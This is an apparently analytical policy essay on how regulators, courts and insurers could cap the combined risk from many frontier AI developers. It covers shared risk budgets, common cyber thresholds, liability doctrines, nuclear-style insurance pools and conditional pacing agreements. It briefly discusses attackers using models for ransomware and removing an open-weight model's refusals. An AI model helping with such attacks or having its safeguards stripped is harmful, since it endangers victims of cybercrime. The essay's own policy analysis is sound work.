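If the eight followers are substitutes, improving seven of them would prevent no attacks, because attackers would move to the eighth. Improving all eight would cut the number of attacks from 15 to six. Each follower therefore has a good argument for an exemption, but the regulator has a strong reason to exempt none of them.

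### Scaling duties to size, marginal risk or absolute risk

Marginal risk is the worst basis for lighter duties. If the eight followers are substitutes, a regulator that relied on it would exempt all of them, and the 15 attacks would still occur.

Smaller developers could reasonably write shorter reports, get more time to prepare them and receive public help. But they should protect a dangerous model as well as a large developer would, because an attack does the same harm to its victims whatever the developer's size. If a start-up cannot afford that protection, a government could pay for some of the testing or security. Without such help, the start-up should delay release until it can protect the model.

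Lighter duties are defensible only if they are based on a model's absolute risk, which depends on what the model can do, how many people use it and whether its weights are public. This approach would still spare most small developers the heavier duties. The quick tests that the EU's code uses to compare similar models could serve as a first check, with a compute threshold low enough to include trailing developers that train efficiently and a separate rule for models trained on a leading developer's outputs. A developer whose model is clearly harmless would have nothing more to do after this check. Only a developer whose model came close to a capability threshold would have to pay for a full evaluation and strong safeguards.

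The first check has to apply to small and trailing developers too. A regulator that exempted them would be assuming that their models are harmless, which is what the check is meant to test.

Scaling duties to each model's absolute risk still would not control the total. A regulator that allowed each developer up to 20 incidents a year would approve the leader and all eight followers, although together they would cause 125 a year if the incidents add up. To prevent that, the regulator would need to limit the total, for example with a risk budget that developers share.

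## How could a regulator measure and cap the total?

To cap aggregate risk, a regulator would have to estimate it, set a limit, and turn that limit into duties for individual developers. It could require all developers to measure from a fixed baseline, apply the same thresholds to them, divide a total risk budget among them, or monitor the whole field and tighten everyone's duties as the total rises. These designs solve different parts of the problem, so a regulator could combine them.

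### A fixed baseline

A regulator could choose a date, such as the end of 2023, and require every developer to measure marginal risk against the technology available then. Each developer would also publish its absolute risk. In the earlier example, model M's developer would report 2.0 expected successes a year, 1.5 more than in 2023. It could add that M's marginal risk is only 0.1 compared with the best existing models, but it could not publish that figure alone.

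Koessler and colleagues prefer to measure marginal risk for dangers that existed before AI, such as cyberattacks. But they find it unclear whether the baseline should include current AI systems, and if so, whether it should include the company's own or only its competitors'. Fixing the baseline at a set date settles both questions. It also stops a developer from using the excuse that rivals will be reckless anyway, because the baseline excludes all later models.

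A fixed baseline would also improve the test of whether a model caused a harm. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a risk threshold should cover only harms that would not have occurred without the model. Like Meta's test, this excludes harms that any one of several models could cause. A regulator could instead ask whether the harm would have occurred without any of the models released since 2023.

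*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* warns that comparisons with existing models can become a slippery slope, because many models with poor safeguards are already widespread. A developer can nearly always find one that makes its own model look acceptable.

The same report gives developers two ways to handle uncertainty. They can check that the average estimate of a model's effect is below the threshold or, more strictly, that the upper end of the confidence interval is. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, the group using the models did slightly worse on the main outcome than the internet group, but the upper end of the interval was 2.62 times the internet group's success rate. Under the stricter rule, a regulator that allowed at most a doubling could not have cleared the models without a larger trial.

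The main objection to a fixed baseline is that it becomes outdated. In a few years it will be hard to find novices who have never used a chatbot, and companies will have replaced much of the software that attackers faced in 2023. The regulator could keep the old models and test results, and estimate each year what attackers could do with 2023 tools against current defences, but these estimates would become less certain over time.

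A fixed baseline also cannot cap the total risk by itself. If ten developers have models like M, each will truthfully report an increase of 1.5 successes since 2023. The total increase is also 1.5, not 15, because attackers need only one of the models. The regulator would know that the risk had quadrupled, but not which developer's release to refuse.

### Common thresholds

Another approach is to give every developer the same limit. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, propose minimum thresholds and a shared way of measuring them, while leaving companies free to be stricter. For misuse, they start from a formula that they apply to each kind of attack:

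expected yearly harm = number of attempts × probability of success × harm per success

Anterola and colleagues calculate the harm that AI adds and multiply it by a factor for how the developer releases the model. For ransomware attacks on large companies, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment, they assume 50,000 attempts a year without AI and $4 million of harm from each success. They assume that a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add 5,000 attempts, and that 60% of these would succeed, because Mythos Preview completed AISI's simulated network attack in six of ten attempts. The added harm is then 5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million, or $12 billion a year.

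For ten kinds of attack together, the added harm is $67.9 billion a year if anyone can use the model over the internet, on top of an estimated $500 billion without AI. Other forms of release change the result:

| How the developer releases the model | Multiplier | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 2.00 | $135.8 billion |
| Public access over the internet | 1.00 | $67.9 billion |
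| Public access with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | $39.3 billion |
| Access for vetted users only | 0.001 to 0.090 | $0.32 billion |
| Use only inside the company | About 0 | Less than $0.01 billion |

The ranges reflect differences in attackers' skill. The multiplier for vetted access is ninety times higher for the most skilled attackers than for the least skilled, because state hackers can pose as legitimate customers.

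Anterola and colleagues compare these results with $1 billion, the level of damage at which California's law treats an incident as catastrophic. To stay below that figure, a developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of what public access allows (1 ÷ 67.9). The researchers acknowledge that the law's figure applies to a single incident, while theirs is a yearly total from many crimes, most of them small.

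The dollar amounts are very uncertain. Estimates of cybercrime without AI run from $100 billion to $1 trillion a year, and Anterola and colleagues chose the figures for individual attacks so that they add up to $500 billion. The multipliers are their own guesses. When they instead estimated the success rate of the network attack by multiplying the chances of success at each stage, they got 8.4% rather than 60%.

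The total also depends little on the ability being tested for. A model that never completed the simulated attack would still add $49.9 billion in harm, because most of the harm comes from phishing and other simple crimes. This figure is probably too high, because it is based on the assumption that AI gives defenders no help against these crimes. But it also includes only additional attempts. If the model raised the success rate of the existing 50,000 ransomware attempts from 50% to 60%, it would add another $20 billion. The safest conclusion, which the paper emphasises, is that the harm added by unrestricted public access exceeds $1 billion across the paper's whole range for the baseline.

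Their proposed cyber threshold applies, regardless of these amounts, as soon as a model completes the simulated attack even once within a fixed computing budget and number of attempts. OpenAI added safeguards after GPT-5.5 reached its own cyber threshold. Mythos Preview succeeded more often, but Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold for it to trigger. A common threshold would have covered both models.

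Anterola and colleagues require the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero, so that one lucky success can't push a model over the threshold. But with the interval they chose, a single success is enough. Kimi K3, with one success in ten attempts, would have crossed the threshold. A model with a true success rate of 5% would have a 60% chance of failing all ten attempts and not crossing it. With sixty attempts, that chance would fall to about 5%.

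Anterola and colleagues give no figure for biological weapons. Researchers can partly check estimates of cyber risk against crime reports and simulated networks, but sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that nobody can learn from past cases how many attempts to expect, how often they would succeed or how many people they would kill. Models already do very well on tests of planning knowledge, but the practical steps limit an attacker's overall chance of success, and no independently validated test covers the whole process.

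Anthropic's own trials come closest to supplying the figure that Anterola and colleagues left blank. Help from Claude Opus 4 multiplied participants' scores by 1.82 and help from Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just short of the doubling that Anthropic had chosen as a warning level. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials were small and had no published confidence intervals, so these differences could be noise. Anterola and colleagues were right not to invent a figure, since a regulator might have given it as much weight as the cyber estimate.

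Their threshold for AI that automates AI research applies when a company's models improve at least five times faster than their past trend for at least three months. They calculate that Mythos Preview represented progress at 2.7 times the trend. They measure the trend over a fixed period because steady acceleration would otherwise raise the trend, and the threshold might never apply.

### Do common thresholds limit the total?

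Anterola and colleagues do not add up the harm across developers. If ten companies were each progressing at four times their own trend, none would cross the threshold for automated research, however fast the whole field was progressing.

Their cyber figures show the same problem. Suppose ten developers each offer a model like Mythos Preview to vetted users only. Each model alone adds $0.32 billion of harm a year, well below the $1 billion limit. But an attacker whom one developer rejects can apply to the other nine. If the multipliers are the chances of getting access, and the developers' checks fail independently, a ransomware gang's chance of getting at least one model rises from 0.9% to 8.6%. The total harm from all kinds of attack rises to about $3 billion a year, three times the limit, even though every developer meets the standard.

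If the regulator added up the developers' figures, it would overstate the total. For ten models with unrestricted public access, the sum would be $679 billion, but most attackers would gain little from the second model and almost nothing from the tenth.

Common thresholds could still lower the total risk, especially from misuse, by stopping competitors from undercutting one another. But Anterola and colleagues find that no existing body could enforce them. California, for example, can penalise a developer for breaking its own framework but not for missing a shared standard. They see the EU's code of practice or a successor to California's law as possible routes to enforcement.

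### A shared risk budget

Aircraft designers already work with a divided budget. Their limit for a catastrophic failure, one in a billion per flight-hour, comes from a limit on the total. European guidance on certifying large aeroplanes explains the reasoning. Serious accidents from operational and aircraft-related causes had historically occurred about once per million flight-hours, and failures of aircraft systems had caused about a tenth of them. Regulators therefore decided that all system failures together should cause no more than one serious accident per ten million flight-hours. They assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible failures that could be catastrophic, and gave each an equal share:

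limit for each failure = 10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight-hour

According to the guidance, the number 100 is arbitrary, but it gives the team designing each system a fixed target. Without such a number, nobody could tell whether an aircraft met the overall limit until engineers had analysed all its systems together. But if an aircraft had 200 such failures, each exactly at its limit, the total risk would be twice what the regulators intended.

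Suppose an AI regulator accepts a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of a catastrophic accident from the whole industry. Ten developers would each get 1 in 100,000. If ten more enter and receive the same allowance, the permitted total doubles to 1 in 5,000. To prevent that, the regulator would have to cut every share to 1 in 200,000, which means the original ten would have to halve their risk. The regulator could avoid this by keeping half the budget in reserve from the start, but the original ten would then have to meet the lower limit even if no newcomers arrived.

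Existing developers might ask for *grandfathering*, which means keeping their old allowances. Once those allowances used up the budget, no newcomer could enter, however safe its model was. Grandfathering based on past risk would be even worse. If one careless developer out of ten had caused half the industry's risk, it would get an allowance of 1 in 20,000, nine times the 1 in 180,000 that each of the others would get. The regulator would have to accept some grandfathering for open-weight models anyway, because it cannot recall them and has to count their risk every year.

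A regulator can safely check the total accident risk by adding the developers' shares, because the chance that at least one developer has an accident cannot exceed the sum of their individual chances, whether or not they share a cause. If all ten depend on one safeguard with a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing each year, the total risk is only a tenth of the budget. The regulator might still refuse to relax the limit, because a failure would affect all ten developers at once.

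Adding up the developers' shares is less safe for misuse, because attackers can combine models. In the earlier two-step attack, either model alone raised the chance of success by three percentage points, but the two together raised it by fifteen. If each developer had an allowance of four points and tested only its own model, both would comply, even though the combined increase was nearly twice their total allowance of eight points.

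Some regulators cap the total risk from a company's activity and let the company decide how to divide it among different dangers. The United States used to set separate limits of 30 in a million for three dangers from a rocket launch: explosive debris, toxic release and blast. Koessler and colleagues report that it replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million, which is about the same total. An operator can now accept more danger from debris if it reduces the danger from toxic release. This works because one operator controls all three dangers. If ten AI developers shared a single limit without individual allowances, one of them could use it all.

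The regulator would also have to choose the size of the budget. Koessler and colleagues cite a review in which the accepted yearly chance of an accident killing 1,000 people varied by industry and country, from one in a million to one in 100 billion. British regulators considered one in 10,000 unacceptable for the transport of dangerous substances, so the budget in this example is generous.

The most serious objection is that nobody could verify a developer's share of the total risk. A developer would need about 300,000 years without an accident to show from experience alone, with 95% confidence, that its yearly risk is below 1 in 100,000. It would have to rely heavily on expert judgement instead, because it lacks the component failure rates that engineers use in other industries. Koessler and colleagues warn that strict limits encourage companies to produce artificially low estimates. A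 developer whose share had been halved might find it cheaper to lower its estimate than to improve its safeguards.

Regulators could make their own risk estimates, or ask separate assessors to judge different steps of an attack so that no single assessor controls the final figure. Until such estimates become more reliable, a risk budget would be more useful for planning safeguards than for approving or refusing releases.

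### A body that watches the whole field

A regulator responsible for the whole field would track the total risk and announce in advance the levels at which every developer's duties become stricter. It would not have to assign each developer an exact share. Koessler and colleagues describe a two-level system that many industries use for single activities. Risk above the upper level is unacceptable, whatever it would cost to reduce. Between the two levels, a company must keep reducing risk until the cost of doing so is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. A regulator could apply the same system to AI developers collectively.

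It would probably have to start with events it can observe instead of estimates of risk. The following levels are invented:

| What the body observes | What every developer must do |
|---|---|
| No model completes a realistic simulated network attack | Test new models and report incidents |
| Models from two developers complete it | Vet users who want the strongest cyber abilities |
| An open-weight model completes it | Delay further open releases with this ability until the body judges defences adequate |

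In 2026, the field would have moved from the first row to the last in about three months. A regulator that needed a year to consult on each change would have acted too late, so it would have to settle the duties beforehand.

European nature law already requires regulators to consider combined effects. Under the EU Habitats Directive of 1992, authorities must assess any plan or project likely to have a significant effect on a protected site, "either individually or in combination with other plans or projects". They may approve it only after making sure it will not damage the site's integrity. A farm near a protected bog cannot get approval just by showing that its nitrogen pollution adds little to everyone else's.

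If a regulator applied this rule to AI, a rival's dangerous model would reduce how much more risk the regulator could accept. Under a post-AI baseline, the rival's model would instead make the next model look safer.

The Netherlands eased its nature rules through a national programme that let projects adding only a small amount of nitrogen go ahead without an individual permit, because the government expected other measures to bring the total down. In 2019 the highest Dutch administrative court struck the programme down because those future reductions were not certain enough, and many farming and building projects stalled. An AI regulator could be similarly tempted to approve models now because it expects better defences later.

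Combined assessment can be unfair to latecomers. The regulator may refuse the last developer to apply, even if its model is the safest, because earlier models already account for all the risk the cap allows. It could reduce this unfairness by reviewing existing models at the same time as new ones.

A regulator would also need to know which developers deserve the most attention, and size could be a misleading guide. *CoVaR* (2016), by Tobias Adrian and Markus Brunnermeier, measures a bank's risk by estimating how large the whole financial system's losses could become when that bank is in distress, then subtracting the figure for when the bank is in its normal state. Suppose a large bank splits into ten smaller clones with the same investments. When one clone is in trouble, they all are, so each clone has the same measured risk as the original bank, even though a rule based on size might exempt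 all ten.

Suppose ten AI developers each have a 1% chance a year that their safeguards fail. If the failures are independent, the average number of failures across all ten is 1.09 in a year when developer A's safeguards fail and 0.09 in a year when they hold, a difference of one. If all ten use the same safeguard, they fail together, so the difference is ten, although A's own risk is still 1%. Removing A would not change the chance of a failure at the other nine, so an assessment of A's marginal risk could miss the danger of all ten failing at once.

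A regulator could use this measure to find where shared failures would be worst, but not to divide a budget among developers. Each of the ten developers with the same safeguard would get a score of ten, and the scores would add up to 100. The measure also shows that failures occur together, but not which developer caused them. Adrian and Brunnermeier could use years of market data, while AI has no equivalent record of failures. Tests of whether different models make the same mistakes might be a rough substitute.

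Tightening everyone's duties together gives each developer little reason to hold back, which is the main objection to it. If one of ten developers pushes the total over a level, the other nine bear most of the burden of the new duties. Developers may even rush to release their models before a level takes effect. Applying the duties to existing models would reduce the rush, but that is impossible for weights people have already downloaded. The levels should therefore be well below the point of serious danger. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* advises a similar margin, and suggests that a limit for open-weight models might be halfway to a human expert's ability.

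### What nobody can yet measure

All four designs need better information than regulators have. One open problem that Ziosi and colleagues list is how to describe risk so that developers' results can be compared and used to detect a build-up across the whole field. They classify this as a failure to apply existing methods, not a lack of scientific consensus. That seems optimistic, because they also find no consensus on how to model interacting risks when there is little historical data.

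Regulators would struggle even to add up the risks of one AI system. According to Ziosi and colleagues, developers usually judge each kind of risk separately and say little about the combination. Other industries sometimes use a weighted sum, or accept more of one risk if another falls by at least as much. It is unclear how to compare money lost in cyberattacks with deaths, discrimination or reduced public trust, or whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole system unacceptable. A regulator would have to answer these questions before combining the risks of many systems.

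A regulator would also need to know where companies have built AI models into their products, how people use them and what harm results. Companies publish little of this. Many incident databases depend on voluntary reports, so they tend to overrepresent cases that attract attention. Developers often use their most advanced models internally before releasing them, and outsiders know even less about this internal use. Few safeguards have been in use long enough for anyone to know how reliable they are.

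Companies and governments each hold only some of the facts needed for the formula of attempts, success and harm, so neither can estimate the total without the other. Koessler and colleagues point out that companies know what their models can do and how customers use them, while governments have intelligence about attackers and society's weak points.

Loss of control has no historical record, so regulators would have to rely on expert judgements. Ziosi and colleagues say that researchers have not adequately explored how to use such judgements for frontier AI, and that a precise number can hide how uncertain the judgements are. Suppose a developer's share of the risk budget is 1 in 100,000, and experts put its yearly risk anywhere between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million. The developer's risk might be a hundred times its share or only a tenth of it.

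## How could developers be made to answer for a shared risk?

Regulators may never measure each developer's share of the total risk well enough to cap it. They could instead change what developers stand to lose. Courts could make several developers pay for a harm that each blames on the others, and an insurance pool could charge all of them for one company's accident. Developers could also promise to be careful as long as their rivals are too.

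### The "but for" test

Someone who sues for negligence usually has to prove that the harm would not have happened *but for* the defendant's carelessness. Like Meta's "uniquely enable" test, this considers only the difference one developer made, so it fails when the other developers would have caused the same harm anyway. Each developer can then avoid liability by pointing to the others, and the victims get no compensation.

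Courts faced this problem long before AI. When two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed, many American courts treat each fire as a substantial factor in the loss, so anyone who carelessly started one of them is liable. Both fires reached the house, though, whereas an attacker may have used only one of three available models, and the victims may be unable to prove which.

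In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), a case decided by Britain's highest court, several employers had negligently exposed workers to asbestos, and the workers had developed mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs. Scientists could not establish whose asbestos had caused the cancer, so no worker could prove that he would have stayed healthy if a particular employer had not exposed him. The court decided that an employer could be held liable if it had materially increased a worker's risk of the disease.

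In *Barker v Corus* (2006), the same court limited each employer's liability to its share of that risk. Parliament reversed this for mesothelioma within months. A victim can now collect the full amount from any liable employer, which can claim contributions from the others.

The Supreme Court of California took a different route in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Judith Sindell blamed her cancer on DES, a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy to prevent a miscarriage. About 200 companies had made it, and she could not find out which one had made her mother's pills. The court let her sue manufacturers that together had a substantial share of the market. Each would pay a part of the damages equal to its market share unless it proved it had not made the pills. Over many such cases, each company would pay for roughly the harm its own pills had done.

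### Three models and one attack

Suppose a criminal gang shuts down a hospital group's computers and causes $90 million in damage. Police find that the gang had accounts with developers A and B and had downloaded developer C's open-weight model.

If A's model found the way in, B's wrote the malicious code and C's hid it from the hospitals' defences, the ordinary test of causation may work. The attack would have failed if any one of the three had been missing, so each was a cause. But the test fails if any of the models could have done the whole job.

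Under *Fairchild*, the hospitals would have to prove that each developer was negligent and that its model materially increased the risk. Suppose A's model contributed 60% of the risk, B's 30% and C's 10%. A court that followed *Barker* would make A pay $54 million, B $27 million and C $9 million. Under Parliament's rule for mesothelioma, the hospitals could collect all $90 million from A. That protects the hospitals if C is bankrupt or beyond the court's reach, but the richest developer would then be the most likely to have to pay the full amount, even if its safeguards were the best.

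English courts also keep the *Fairchild* exception narrow. In *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority* (1988), a premature baby's blindness could have been caused by excess oxygen, which was the hospital's fault, or by any of several medical conditions. The House of Lords would not hold the hospital liable merely for adding another possible cause. AI developers could similarly argue that the gang might have relied on its own skill or on ordinary hacking tools.

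*Sindell* has a different weakness. DES pills were much alike, so a company's share of sales was a fair guide to its share of the danger. AI models with similar abilities can have very different safeguards, as in this invented example:

| Developer | Share of users | Dangerous requests that get through | Payment by share of users | Payment by share of risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 1% | $63.0 million | $7.7 million |
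| B | 25% | 10% | $22.5 million | $27.4 million |
| C | 5% | 100% | $4.5 million | $54.9 million |

The last column divides the damages in proportion to each developer's share of users multiplied by the fraction of dangerous requests that get through. If damages were based on market share instead, the most careful developer would pay the most. If the court measured market share by revenue, C might pay nothing, because it gives its model away. Basing damages on share of risk is fairer, but the court would need estimates of how well each developer's safeguards work, which the developers themselves struggle to produce.

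### The missing evidence

The hospitals could ask a court to order A and B to hand over their records of the gang's accounts. Those records might include the gang's prompts and the models' responses, unless the companies had deleted them or the gang had used accounts the police never found.

C has no such records, because its model ran on the gang's own computers. Unless the police seize those computers, nobody may be able to prove that the gang used C's model. Even if the police do, C can blame whoever removed the model's refusals. All three developers might also argue that the gang's crime breaks the link between their conduct and the damage. That argument is weaker if the safeguards were meant to prevent this kind of crime.

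A developer that keeps good records may therefore be easier to sue than one that publishes its weights and keeps none. *Sindell* suggests a way to fix this, by making each developer prove that its model was not involved. A could clear itself with complete records, but C almost never could. C would then pay for attacks that did not involve its model, so a court might first require evidence that attackers often use C's model.

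The hospitals would still have to prove negligence, and a developer might reply that its safeguards were as good as its competitors'. In the *T.J. Hooper* case (1932), two tugboats lost their barges in a storm that radio forecasts had predicted. Few tugs carried reliable radios, but an American appeals court still held the owners liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. A developer that weakens its safeguards to match a competitor's therefore cannot count on industry practice as a defence.

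### How shared liability changes incentives

In the earlier example of three interchangeable models, any one of them raises the yearly risk of a major attack by five percentage points. If an attack would cost $10 billion, the expected harm is $500 million a year. Under the "but for" test, none of the developers pays. If they split the cost equally, each expects to pay $167 million a year, which matches its Shapley share of 1.67 percentage points.

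Suppose good safeguards cost $20 million a year, and a developer that has them owes nothing. The first developer to add them saves $167 million in expected damages, although the risk of an attack hasn't changed. The other two now expect to pay $250 million each, so the second has a stronger reason to follow. The third would then expect to pay the whole $500 million, and once it adds safeguards too, the extra risk disappears. Shared liability therefore gives each developer a reason to act even when its safeguards alone wouldn't reduce the risk.

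This works only if the developers can pay. A start-up with $200 million in assets cannot lose more than that, however much harm it does. If the chance of an attack is 5% a year, its expected loss is at most $10 million a year, so it would save money by skipping the $20 million safeguards. Lawyers call such a company *judgment-proof*.

The law is also unsettled. Several American states have rejected market-share liability, and no court is bound to extend it from pills to AI models. The White House created a task force in October 2026 to consider, among other things, how existing liability laws could apply to AI companies, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

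### The nuclear insurance pool

American nuclear operators share the cost of an accident that would bankrupt any one of them. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, when private insurers would not cover the worst possible accident and companies were reluctant to build reactors without cover. The operator of each large plant now buys about $500 million of liability insurance. If an accident costs more than that, the operators of all the country's large reactors must contribute up to about $160 million per reactor, in yearly instalments.

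With roughly 95 reactors, the two layers of coverage total about $16 billion. The industry's liability ends there, and Congress would have to decide what to do about any further damage. After a serious enough accident, operators give up most of their legal defences, so victims don't have to prove negligence.

Congress added the shared layer in 1975, and no accident has yet been costly enough to trigger it. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island led to about $71 million in claims and legal costs, which the first layer covered.

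A similar pool for AI would suit harms that several models contributed to, because all members would pay no matter which model was to blame. It would also avoid some of the difficulty of pricing an unfamiliar risk, since members would pay most of the money after an accident, not before.

But sharing the cost weakens each member's own reason to be careful. Suppose ten developers each have a 1% chance a year of causing a $10 billion accident, and each pays $1 billion whenever any of them has one. A developer that halves its own risk lowers its expected payments by $5 million a year. Without the pool, it would save $50 million a year, if it could pay for the whole accident. The other $45 million goes to its nine competitors. This gives them a strong reason to make it careful, provided they can find out how careful it is.

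### Peer inspection

After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to check on one another. Its teams, which include experts from other operators, inspect and grade each plant about every two years. INPO keeps the grades confidential, but chief executives learn how their plants compare with others. The grades also affect how much operators pay the industry's mutual insurer to cover damage to their plants.

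An industry body can put considerable pressure on its members. Regulators shut the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1987 after finding that its operators had slept on duty. Criticism of the owner's management by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) then helped push out the owner's two top executives. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 study of the institute *Hostages of Each Other*, because a serious accident at one plant could turn the public against them all.

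AI developers have a similar interest in one another's conduct, but peer inspection would be harder for them. Most American utilities had their own territories when INPO began, so they lost little by sharing what they knew. AI developers compete for the same customers and guard their training methods. INPO could also rely on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to close a plant that ignored its advice. No operator can avoid the pool, because nobody can legally run a commercial reactor without a licence, whereas developers generally don't need one to publish a model's weights.

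### Would insurers make developers safer?

Insurance can make a company less careful because someone else pays for the damage, an effect economists call moral hazard. Insurers can counter it by inspecting customers, charging careful ones less, and refusing to cover the worst. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) examines when these efforts are enough to make people safer overall. Some insurers have enforced safety codes and paid for safety research, while others have underpriced risks to win customers or encouraged box-ticking.

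Trout expects insurers to help most with catastrophic accidents that harm people outside the market for a product, because bystanders can't put pressure on a company by abandoning its product as customers can. Frontier AI seems to fit this pattern. Developers are racing for market share, many of their founders are probably overconfident, and competitors benefit from safety research they did not pay for.

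Trout does not expect insurers to cover these catastrophes adequately without a legal requirement. The proposed law would require a few major developers to buy insurance that covers only catastrophes, preferably from a single mutual insurer that they own together. A single mutual would also have no incentive to win customers by asking fewer questions. The law would ban *pure captives*, insurers that belong entirely to the company they insure.

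The mutual would cover only "a few major developers", which is a weakness for aggregate risk. A follower outside it could offer the same dangerous ability without paying a premium or accepting an inspection. Trout's conclusions also come from economic theory and other industries, not from evidence that insurance has changed how AI developers behave. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which would benefit from a larger market, though it did not fund this research.

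### Losses that strike many insurers at once

An insurer relies on its customers having accidents at different times. Suppose it covers 1,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance a year of a $10 million loss from AI. If the losses are independent, the insurer expects to pay about $100 million a year and has less than a 1% chance of paying at least twice that. If all the businesses use the same model and a defect affects them all together, the expected payout is still $100 million a year, but the insurer now has a 1% chance each year of losing $10 billion. Other insurers whose customers use the model would face large claims on the same day.

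*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the market is already concentrated, with three companies providing the models behind more than 80% of deployments. It also reports that insurers have taken on much of the risk without charging for it, because older policies cover some losses from AI by not excluding them. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. In another survey, only one business in five said it had a mature way of governing autonomous AI agents.

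Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude losses from failures at model providers for now, because nobody can yet insure them safely. This could keep insurers solvent, but it would leave businesses without cover for the failures most likely to hit them all at the same time.

A sudden withdrawal of insurance can do further damage. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers stopped covering terrorism, which held up construction and grounded aircraft. In the worst case Trout and colleagues describe, an AI catastrophe with about $100 billion in direct damage could reduce economic output by several trillion dollars. They suggest the largest risks may need a mutual insurer for frontier developers, government support, and catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if a specified disaster occurs. Their report's many contributors include people from insurers, Anthropic and OpenAI, not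 all of whom endorsed every claim.

### Promises that depend on other promises

A payout is of little use after a catastrophe that destroys the courts and insurers too, so developers would also have to agree on precautions beforehand. The main difficulty is the prisoner's dilemma named in the title of Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Suppose two developers each value the outcome at 3 if both slow down and 1 if both race. If only one slows down, it gets 0 and its rival gets 4. Each does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 1 instead of 3.

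A conditional commitment binds a company only if others are bound as well. If each developer promises to slow down provided the other does, neither risks slowing down alone and getting a payoff of 0. Once both promises take effect, neither can get 4 by racing alone. Both therefore do better by making the promise, as long as they can enforce it. Anthropic's promises that depend on what competitors do use part of this idea, but Anthropic wrote them by itself and can change them without anyone else's agreement.

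When an agreement involves many developers, its chance of taking effect depends heavily on how many must join first. If ten developers are each 90% likely to join, and their decisions are independent, there is only a 35% chance that all ten will. An agreement that takes effect once eight have joined has a 93% chance of starting, though it may leave up to two developers outside. The Paris climate agreement used a threshold of this kind, taking effect after at least 55 countries responsible for at least 55% of the world's emissions had joined.

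Each developer also needs to know whether the others are keeping their promises. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei proposed that independent evaluators work permanently inside each company. They would check training and safety practices as well as finished models. They would also have offices, badges and company laptops (Los Angeles Times, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, 2026). Anthropic committed to this without waiting for anyone else, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would follow.

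Evaluators inside a company could notice a secret training run that outsiders would miss. But their independence depends on who chooses and pays them. An opinion piece in The American Conservative, *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. Under a conditional agreement, evaluators would also need to answer to the other members, who would be relying on their findings.

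### The antitrust problem

Competitors that agree to release products more slowly may be breaking the law. Under the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, a court could treat an agreement on the pace of AI development as a restriction on output or innovation, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. Existing legal protection for joint research would cover only part of such an agreement.

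Announcing a condition in public can also create antitrust risk. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled a case against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons. Valassis had used a public call with investors to describe the terms on which it would end a price war with its only rival, and the FTC treated this as an invitation to collude.

Sharing information about dangers is much easier to defend. American authorities said in 2014 that companies could properly share technical information about cyber threats. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* points out that this guidance doesn't settle whether companies may coordinate release dates or the pace of development. Current and former officials have mostly doubted that AI companies need an antitrust exemption. Stanley Woodward, who leads antitrust enforcement at the Justice Department, has offered to meet any frontier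 developer with a concern.

Amodei asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for certain safety conversations. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, saw no need for one when the companies were only talking about safety, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. They may both be right, because talking about safety is different from agreeing to delay a product. The question was still open on 17 November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked contributors to *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether existing law was enough.

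The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulation and an exemption. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of Cohere, objected to letting a few large companies write the rules under a waiver. Their suspicion is reasonable, since a delay that reduces risk can also protect leading companies' profits. An agreement would be easier to trust if its terms were public, smaller developers could join, and it did not cover prices or customers.

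### What the initiatives of 2026 bind anyone to do

In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies wrote in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" (quoted in Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing progress across the whole frontier. The version that thezvi reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* had 1,224 signatures, and thezvi stresses that the signatories are not asking anyone to slow down yet. Fortune (2026) called the letter's language careful and slightly vague.

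The second step in Amodei's September essay, after embedded evaluators, was for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. The third was coordination with other governments, including China's. He thought a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest to achieve, that common tests before release would be harder, and that a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves would be harder still.

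On 29 September, the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. They promised internal controls, a team to check them, an external auditor, and oversight by an independent board committee. The accord names no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

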